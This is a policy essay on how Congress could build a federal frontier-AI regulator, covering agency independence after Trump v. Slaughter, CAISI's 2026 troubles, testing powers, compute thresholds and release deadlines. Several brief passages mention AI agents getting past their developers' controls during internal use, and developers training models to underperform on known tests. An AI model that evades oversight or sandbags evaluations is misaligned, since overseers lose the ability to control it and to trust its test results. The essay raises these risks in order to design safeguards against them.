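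The strongest current argument for using existing agencies is that each danger should go to the agency that knows it best. Executive Order 14409 does roughly this for hacking. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency together set the threshold for a covered model, and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The NSA has the expertise, but part of its job is to break into foreign computers, which gives it a reason to keep some of what it learns about models secret. It also has little experience of regulating American companies in public.

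Dividing the work can also leave nobody in charge. The Commerce Department formally made the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the result of a "war of influence" among the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI czar and others. Congress could fix this without creating a new agency, but it would have to choose an existing one to lead and give it the powers to do so.

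Another objection is that licensing would favour large companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has warned that a licence to develop AI would protect the established firms that ask for one, and Altman's testimony made the suspicion reasonable. The Civil Aeronautics Board, an independent agency that decided which airlines could fly which routes, set a bad precedent. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled airline business and granted none. Congress took away its control over entry in 1978. New airlines still had to satisfy the FAA that they could fly safely, and many did. The board had considered whether the market needed another airline, which existing airlines could dispute, whereas the FAA considered only safety.

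An AI regulator limited to safety would therefore be less likely to shut out competitors, though it could still do so through the cost of compliance. Frontier developers are few and rich, and a threshold can exempt everyone else. But a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach each year, so a threshold that covers six large companies today could cover dozens of small firms later unless someone keeps raising it. This is a stronger reason to be careful about licensing and thresholds than to oppose the agency itself, which could test models and investigate accidents without licensing anyone.

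Creating a narrow dedicated regulator while existing agencies keep their own fields answers most of these objections. The European Union's AI Act divides the work roughly this way. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most specific uses. Britain chose in 2023 to rely on existing regulators, but also set up a central institute with no regulatory powers to test frontier models. Starting from an existing body would also save time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, even though it took over staff and duties from other agencies.

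### A bureau, a single head or a commission

Many American safety regulators are bureaus inside larger departments. The FDA, for example, is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the FAA is part of the Department of Transportation. A bureau can use its department's lawyers and recruiters and has a cabinet secretary to argue for it, but the secretary can normally overrule it.

Congress can restrict a department secretary's power over a bureau within the department. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, but a statute forbids the Treasury Secretary to delay its rules or intervene in its enforcement cases. A similar clause could protect an AI bureau from the Commerce Secretary, but not from the president.

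A department's other work can also conflict with regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up because critics thought it favored promotion over regulation. According to Transformer, some legislators have similar doubts about the Commerce Department, whose mission is to promote economic growth, and have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon. None of these is obviously neutral. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Pentagon buys their products.

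An agency outside the departments can have a single head, like the Environmental Protection Agency, or several, like the FTC. A single head can decide quickly and is clearly accountable, but the agency's policy can reverse when the president changes. The FTC has five seats with overlapping seven-year terms, and at most three members may belong to one party. This arrangement slows changes of policy, and commissioners who lose a vote can publish a dissent. It also slows other decisions, which is a problem for an agency that might have to decide within days whether to hold back a model. Congress accepted the delays mainly to make the agency independent, and that independence rested on a rule limiting the president's power to dismiss commissioners.

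### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the FTC in 1933 because they disagreed about policy. The FTC's statute lists only "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" as grounds for removal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limit on removal. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" (making rules and deciding cases), so the president didn't need full control of its members. Congress relied on the ruling when it set up dozens of later commissions.

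The Court began to doubt that reasoning in the 1980s and narrowed the exception in a series of cases from 2010. In 2020 it struck down the protection from dismissal of the CFPB's single director. By then it recognised only two exceptions to the president's power to dismiss, one for expert commissions without substantial executive power and one for minor officers who had narrow duties and didn't make policy.

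In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without citing any of the statutory grounds for removal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him six to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone else who exercises it must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will. The Court held that the FTC exercises that power because it issues binding rules, decides cases internally and sues in federal court.

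Those are most of the things an AI regulator would do. The ruling formally covers only the FTC, and the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. Even so, a new statute letting the president dismiss AI commissioners only for cause would probably fail as soon as a president challenged it.

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Trump could not fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, without cause (The Daily Signal, *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*). *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. The Court based the Fed's protection on its "distinct historical tradition", which an AI agency founded in 2027 would lack.

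The dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get an exemption, and predicted "chaos" over the questions the majority left open. One of those questions, whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom an agency's head appoints, matters a good deal for AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may also affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants. If testers could lose their jobs over an unwelcome result, the secure careers that, in Gailmard and Patty's model, make expertise worth acquiring would be at risk too.

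### How much independence a new statute can still secure

After *Slaughter*, the bias that Congress must weigh when it delegates is largely the president's, so Congress should put more in the statute the more presidents differ. In the earlier example, the variance of the shocks was 9 and the staff could foresee 80% of it, which left 1.8. Suppose that presidents alternate between wanting 2 units more caution than Congress and 2 units less. A commission with members from both parties might settle near the middle, leaving Congress with an average loss of about 1.8. An agency that follows each president adds 4 to that loss, for a total of 5.8, which is still better than the 9 Congress would lose under a fixed rule. But if the presidents are each 3 units away, the loss is 10.8 and Congress does better to write the rule itself.

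Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers if it had expected presidents to control them. Gorsuch also pointed out that taking the powers back would probably require enough votes to override a veto. A new statute could avoid this problem by giving the powers an expiry date, since a president can't veto a lapse. But gridlock could then end a power that nearly everyone wants to keep. The federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants against terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because Congress didn't renew it in time.

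According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require Senate confirmation of the regulator's leaders, set a quorum (the number of members a commission needs in order to act), or require more than a bare majority for decisions. Confirmation lets senators block a bad nominee, but it doesn't stop the president from removing a leader they have confirmed.

The effect of a voting rule depends on its wording. If a five-member commission can have at most three members from one party and needs four votes for any decision, the president's party can't act alone. If the president dismisses the two opposition members, the remaining three can't act at all. But if the rule requires four-fifths of the members in office, those three can act if they all agree. Requiring four votes stops a president from using the agency against a rival company, but it also lets a president who wants no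 regulation block it by emptying enough seats. The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed member Gwynne Wilcox.

Ordinary administrative law has a similar bias towards inaction. A court can reject an agency's decision if the stated reasons are a pretence. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's explanation seemed contrived. This power would make it harder for a White House to order a politically motivated ban on a model. But courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a law, so they would offer little help against a regulator that ignored a dangerous model.

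Congress could also separate testing from enforcement. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may have independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. One example is GAO, Congress's auditor, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. A similar office could evaluate AI models and report to Congress independently of the White House. It couldn't fine a company or stop a release, because the Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

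It might also be possible to protect the head of a pure testing body inside the executive branch, on the argument that testing alone is not executive power over private parties. But when Roberts accepted that some offices lack executive power, he gave the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). It would be unwise to design an agency that relies on the testing argument alone.

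### CAISI's year without protection

CAISI is an AI body with none of these protections. It has no statute of its own, so its director has no fixed term and no legal protection from dismissal, and a superior can change any of the director's duties.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but he was out after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign when the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. The Daily Signal reported instead that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. A Commerce official thanked him and said that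 the department had decided to move in a different direction, which is compatible with the Post's story but doesn't confirm it.

Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over in late April and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary", and Axios' *Scoop* reported that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. But in April the department had announced Fall as "the next Director", and the words The Daily Signal quoted did not suggest a short stay. Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced out both men. The public evidence is thinner for Fall, since the department confirmed a resignation and no detailed account contradicts it. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and still held the post in early November.

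The limits on publication began in June. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal connected the instruction to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The fears are reasonable, because a detailed report on what a model can break into might help an attacker, but they are a stronger reason to withhold details than to withhold every report.

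Some politicians in both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026). He argued that its findings help outside researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the instruction.

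CAISI has continued to publish some work, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST lists several later items, including the October guide to handling incidents and evaluations of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but no new evaluation of an American company's model. When the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models after about two weeks, the public heard about CAISI's findings from Anthropic, which announced that the centre's researchers thought its safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The researchers may well have been right, but a company shouldn't be the one to announce its own test results.

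CAISI also seems to have had little influence on the government's main decisions. According to Transformer, CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took the model offline, but the evaluation made little difference to the outcome. NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months* noted that in July the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws.

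In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce official added that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

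Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's AI Security Institute gives the second view some support. It is also part of a government department and has no regulatory powers, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Yet Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents credited the British institute with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Being close to political leaders doesn't have to ruin a testing body, but it is more worrying when those leaders can also replace its director within days and decide whether anyone sees its results.

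### Safeguards that don't depend on dismissal rules

Congress could require the regulator's head to have relevant qualifications, as it did for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) after Hurricane Katrina. FEMA's administrator must have experience of emergency management and at least five years in executive posts. President George W. Bush objected that the requirement would exclude many of the best candidates. In 2025 the Trump administration got around it by putting David Richardson, who had no background in emergency management, in charge of FEMA for about six months without nominating him as administrator. A statute for an AI regulator should therefore apply the same requirements to acting heads. These requirements would still not restrict removals. Burns does not seem to have been removed for a lack of technical knowledge, and a stricter rule against recent industry employees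 would have excluded him from the start.

A duty to publish would have helped CAISI more. The statute could require the regulator to release a summary of every evaluation within a fixed period and send the dangerous details to Congress in a classified annex. The wording has to be firm. Under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI was to publish evaluations of how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, but only "as appropriate". By August 2026, according to reports Khanna cited, CAISI had stopped publishing that part of its findings.

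Even a firm duty needs someone who can enforce it. A 1990 statute requires the government to produce a national assessment of climate change every four years. The Bush administration missed a deadline, environmental groups sued, and in 2007 a judge ordered the government to produce the report. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the people writing the next assessment and shut down the website that held the earlier ones. Officials can also comply only nominally, by classifying too much or publishing a summary too vague to use. Congress could reduce these risks by saying who may sue and by letting an inspector general review what the agency withholds.

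Congress can also require the regulator to report to it directly, without White House clearance. Several financial regulators can already, by statute, send Congress testimony and legislative proposals without prior approval. After *Slaughter*, though, an official who uses this right to contradict the president can expect to be fired. A report also achieves nothing unless legislators act on it. Khanna gave the Commerce Department until 1 September to answer his questions, but members of the minority party can't normally subpoena a reply.

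The law could also require the president to explain a dismissal to Congress, but a similar requirement recently did little to protect inspectors general. By law, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 without giving either. A federal judge later found the removals unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could then have given the notice and dismissed them again.

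State enforcement is the safeguard a president can least control, because no president can dismiss a state attorney general and a single willing state can bring a case. Congress could let state attorneys general enforce the federal statute in court, as it has done with some consumer protection laws, or leave states free to enforce their own laws. California's attorney general can already seek penalties from frontier developers who break the state's 2025 transparency law.

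However, states don't have access to classified tests, and few could employ people who understand frontier models. Attorneys general often run for higher office, so some may choose defendants for their fame rather than the danger they pose. Congress can also stop states from acting. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which two House members circulated as a draft in June 2026, would put CAISI into law but block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Letting states enforce a federal statute might also raise a constitutional problem. In 1997 the Supreme Court objected that a gun control law left state officers to carry out a federal programme without meaningful presidential control, and *Slaughter* makes that objection look more serious.

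### Independence and democratic control

Many people think the president should control the regulator. Roberts's opinion in *Slaughter* rests partly on the idea that officials must "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people". Voters who dislike the government's AI policy can vote against the president or the president's party, but they can't vote out five commissioners with seven-year terms. Those commissioners might block useful models for years out of excessive caution, or let dangerous ones through because they had grown close to the industry.

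The usual defence of independence comes from central banking. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates too far, because growth comes first and inflation later. Governments face a similar temptation with AI, because the benefits of releasing a model (investment, popular products, a lead over China) arrive quickly, while a disaster might happen under the next president or never. But a central bank has a target that anyone can check. If inflation stays at 8%, the public knows the bank has failed. There is no comparable figure for AI safety, and several quiet years could mean the regulator was excellent or lucky. It would therefore be harder to tell when an independent AI regulator had gone wrong, and Congress would have less reason to trust it with the autonomy of a central bank.

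Accountability to the president works only if voters can find out what the president's officials decided and why. For a safety regulator, this matters most before anything has gone wrong, because after a disaster everyone will know. In 2026 voters largely lacked this information. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published its testing framework by September. CAISI's reviews of American models were also kept inside the government. Voters therefore had little basis for judging how the president was handling the most capable models.

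## Writing powers and discretion into the statute

If Congress wants a regulator to know more about frontier models than voters and most officials did in 2026, it has to give the agency a legal right to information about them. It could then add stronger powers, up to stopping a model's release. Each power requires the staff to make a different decision and have a different skill. Congress has to word each power carefully, because a company facing a costly order will look for gaps in the statute.

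### The powers, from questions to fines

The mildest power is to demand information. The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect wrongdoing, and the AI Now Institute lists this among the powers an AI agency might copy. Staff will find it hard to decide what to ask for if they don't know what records a developer keeps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests some candidates: how much of a company's research AI does by itself, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power between uses.

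Without this power, outsiders have to accept the developer's terms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The concern is reasonable, but the company still decided what the public could read. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) suggests that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator, which could then check whether the public version is complete.

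Congress should probably also exempt the agency from the Paperwork Reduction Act's requirement to get White House approval before putting questions to ten or more people or companies. There may be fewer than ten frontier developers, but the act's regulations normally treat questions to most of an industry as questions to ten or more.

The agency can test models only if developers give it access to them. Release is a natural deadline for a test, but a company may use a model internally for months beforehand, and an AI agent can get past its controls during that time. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, one of the December bills, would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear plants in a similar way.

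Testers have to decide which abilities to look for, how long to keep looking, and how much a developer can change a model before it needs another test. They also need to be skilled at drawing out a model's full abilities, since a tester who gives it poor instructions could report that a dangerous model is safe. The Constitution limits how the agency can demand access. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that most businesses must have a chance to contest an inspection demand before a neutral decision-maker. Congress should provide a quick process for these challenges, because a company could otherwise use the dispute to delay the test.

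An agency with the power to set standards decides how much protection is enough. It might require a model's safeguards to withstand a skilled attacker for a certain number of hours. To choose that number well, its staff need to know how attackers work and how a developer might pass the test without making the model safer. If the agency can't set standards, it can only hold companies to their own. Khan notes that the annual audits in OpenAI's proposal would test a company's compliance with its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asked Congress to have the government set binding standards instead.

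When the FAA finds a dangerous defect that other aircraft of the same design probably share, it tells owners what to fix and by when. An AI regulator might similarly order a developer to repair a safeguard or restrict what its internal agents can reach. Its staff would have to judge whether the repair works. For instance, a developer might retrain a model to refuse one kind of request, but the model might still comply when the request is worded differently. If they can't tell, they could specify the result and let the developer choose the method, but they would still need to test the result.

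To block or suspend a model, officials have to predict harm. A confidential draft bill that Anthropic gave to legislators would define this power narrowly. The government could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

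Even with these figures, officials would have to estimate the damage and decide what counts as imminent. A model that could help someone make a pathogen next year might not qualify. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power covers models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). That wording sets no minimum amount of damage, but it would also exclude slower dangers unless another part of the act covers them. The agency has to act before open-weight models are released, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

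The agency could also fine companies that break the rules. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, which is trivial for companies worth hundreds of billions. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The agency has to decide how serious a violation was and what the company knew, so its lawyers will need engineers who can read training records. It may also need a jury, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants have a right to one when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks penalties for securities fraud, so the commission couldn't use its own judges. The ruling may not apply to every new duty in an AI statute, but Congress could avoid the dispute by sending fines to federal court from the start.

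### What courts require

From 1984, courts had to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Federal officials had required herring boat owners to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, though the statute was unclear on whether they could. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. They can give weight to the agency's view but don't have to follow it.

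Suppose an AI statute requires a test for every new "model" and doesn't define the word. A developer releases a modified version of an old model, the agency demands a test, and the developer sues. After *Loper Bright*, the court decides whether the modified version is a new model. But if the statute refers to a "model, as the agency defines that term by rule", Congress has given the decision to the agency. The court then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of the grant and gave good reasons. The *Loper Bright* majority accepted this kind of express delegation and said Congress can also give an agency flexibility by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

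Broad wording is less useful for very large powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and used it to push electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. Under what is known as the major questions doctrine, the Court held that an agency claiming a power of such economic and political importance needs clear authorisation from Congress, and that this phrase wasn't clear enough.

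The Court reached a similar result in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. It held that a statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency didn't let him impose tariffs, a large power that Congress hadn't mentioned. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

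An AI regulator with a general duty to "promote safety" would therefore have a weak legal basis for ordering companies to slow down their research. The SAFE AI Act is more explicit. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Companies could challenge how CAISI used the power, but they would have trouble arguing that Congress never meant to grant it.

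Congress can also delegate too much. The nondelegation doctrine requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service in poor and rural areas. Telecommunications companies pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the amount. The challengers argued that Congress should have capped the amount with a number or a rate. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress had given enough guidance by specifying whom the fund should serve and what kinds of service it could pay for, and by limiting the FCC to raising what was "sufficient".

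Since 1935, the Supreme Court hasn't struck down a statute for delegating too much legislative power, so an AI law that names the harms to prevent and the companies it covers should be fairly safe. But three justices wanted a stricter test in 2025, which is a reason to draft carefully.

The AI Now Institute recommends that the statute expressly empower the agency to interpret any ambiguities and resolve any major questions. The aim is right, but a clause this broad might not work. A judge could doubt that Congress had decided anything about the particular power in dispute. The clause might also violate the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress from giving an agency unlimited discretion. Naming each power the agency has and each term it may define would be more tedious but safer.

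Tobacco regulation shows how much express wording can matter. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's attempt to regulate cigarettes under its general authority over drugs and medical devices. Nine years later, Congress gave the agency express power over tobacco and let it extend the law to other tobacco products by rule. In 2016 the FDA extended it to e-cigarettes, which had barely reached the American market when Congress passed the law. A vaping company argued that Congress had delegated too much power, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2020.

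An express grant of discretion still has limits. Federal law exempts executives and professionals from overtime pay and lets the Labor Department define those terms. The department has long used a minimum salary as part of the definition. In September 2024 an appeals court upheld a minimum of $684 a week because Congress had expressly delegated the definition. Two months later, a Texas judge struck down an increase to $1,128. The judge reasoned that at that level, salary would largely replace the test Congress had set, which was the kind of work a person did.

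### A threshold of 10^26 operations

The definition of a covered model decides which models the law applies to. Biden's order and California's law both used a threshold of 10^26 operations, meaning the individual calculations a computer performs during training. For the main stage of training, called pretraining, engineers estimate the total as:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A developer that trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens uses about 10^26 operations. Later stages of training add more operations, which California also counts.

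A number like this has advantages. A developer can work out before training whether the law will apply, and an inspector can check the answer from computing records without knowing much about what the model can do. An official can't easily lower the number for one company and raise it for another.

The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A discussion on the forum LessWrong under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training and that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10^26. A law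 that relied on a 10^26 threshold alone would therefore have missed most of the year's releases from one of the leading developers.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion for regulation. He said a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

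A lower threshold would help for a while. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. A model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would therefore keep models of that capability covered for about two years, and agencies often take longer than that to write a major rule.

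Other simple measures have their own gaps. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. It doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital cites three Claude Sonnet models that had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The original FRONTIER Act instead varied duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That protects small companies from heavy costs, but a small company could still release a dangerous model.

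### Who may change the definition

If Congress fixes the number in the statute, only Congress can correct it. California has roughly this arrangement. Its technology department can recommend changes to the definition, but the legislature has to make them.

Congress could instead let the agency raise the threshold but never lower it. This would reassure people who fear that a regulator will gradually start regulating small firms and universities. But the restriction makes sense only if the sole likely mistake is covering too many models, and in 2026 the threshold covered too few. An agency that could only raise the threshold could not have fixed this, because raising it would have excluded even more models.

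Whether the agency should raise or lower the threshold depends on the law's purpose. If Congress wants to regulate only the few most capable models at any time, the agency should raise the threshold as companies spend more on training. If Congress is worried about a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, the agency should lower it as training gets more efficient, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

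A definition based on capabilities would address the danger directly, but it requires more of the agency. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A more basic difficulty is that if the law applies only to models that fail a test, someone must first decide which models to test.

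The EU's AI Act partly solves this by using a number as a presumption. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can argue that the model doesn't. The European Commission can also add models below the line and change the number. An American clause could combine that approach with a capability test:

> (a) A covered model is an AI model that can (1) substantially help a person carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or (2) evade its developer's control in a way that could cause harm on that scale.
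>
> (b) The agency shall define by rule the tests and scores that identify a covered model. It may revise them in either direction if it finds in writing that the new tests or scores identify such models more accurately.
>
> (c) Until the agency has tested a model, it shall presume that the model is a covered model if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, or if it matches a known covered model on short screening tests that the agency publishes. The developer may rebut the presumption with evidence.
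>
> (d) The agency may by rule change the number of operations in (c) to any figure from 10^24 to 10^27.
>
> (e) A rule under (b) expires after two years unless the agency renews it on new evidence. If no rule is in force, the presumption in (c) determines whether a model is a covered model.

Congress makes the main political decision in (a) by naming the dangers and their minimum scale. This gives the agency an intelligible principle and gives a court something to check the tests against, as the Texas judge did with the overtime salary. Because (b) expressly authorizes the agency to define the tests, *Loper Bright* should cause little trouble. The screening tests in (c) would catch an efficient model that falls below the numerical threshold. The range in (d) lets the agency respond to better training methods but stops it from covering every university project.

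The clause leaves the agency to decide how much help is "substantial", a question with no purely technical answer. Small developers would also have to run the screening tests, so the agency would need to keep the tests cheap. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests whose contents it knows, so Congress could ask the agency to keep some of the questions secret.

Congress cannot require a committee to approve each revision, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can override an executive decision only by passing a law. It can instead delay each revision, say by 60 days, so that legislators have time to pass a law blocking it.

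### What happens when the agency misses a deadline

If Congress requires a test before a model is released, it will probably set a deadline, because developers don't want to wait indefinitely. It then has to decide whether, if the agency misses the deadline, the developer can release the model or has to keep waiting.

OpenAI's proposal takes the first approach. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it couldn't block them, and a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time. Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

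Suppose the agency can test four models a month and developers submit six. If developers may release a model when the agency misses its deadline, two untested models come out every month. If they must wait, the backlog grows by two a month and reaches 12 models, or three months of work, after half a year. With enough staff to test six, neither rule would matter much. Congress could therefore cut the agency's budget to weaken a strict law under the first rule, or to make a moderate law severe under the second.

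Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. This depended on her willingness to keep asking for more data while the company pressed for a decision. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for approval.

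The EPA's reviews of new chemicals show how requiring a regulator's decision first can delay products. Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if the agency took no action within 90 days. Congress then required the agency to reach a decision before production could begin, and most reviews have since run past the deadline. The agency has to refund the company's fee when it is late, but this does little for a company waiting to sell its product.

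Merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information, which extends the wait until after the companies have answered. An AI statute could work similarly, permitting ordinary models automatically and extending the wait if early tests find something worrying. If a model scores above a danger level in those tests, its release should probably wait for a decision, because a delay that costs the developer money is less serious than a biological attack, which nobody can undo. This system would still depend on having enough staff to run the early tests on time.

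### The case for narrow discretion

Many companies would accept strict rules more readily than vague ones. A developer commits money to chips and data centres years before it knows what its models will be able to do, and it can't plan around a power to stop any "unacceptably risky" model. Investors will assume the regulator will use the power harshly or favour well-connected companies. Small firms suffer more from this uncertainty because they can't afford many lawyers.

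Political misuse is a more serious worry. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline during the company's dispute with the administration. It may have had sound reasons, but outsiders had little way to tell whether it acted mainly because of the danger or the dispute. A future administration could do the same to a company whose owner supports the other party. A regulator with broad discretion can also favour a company. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it".

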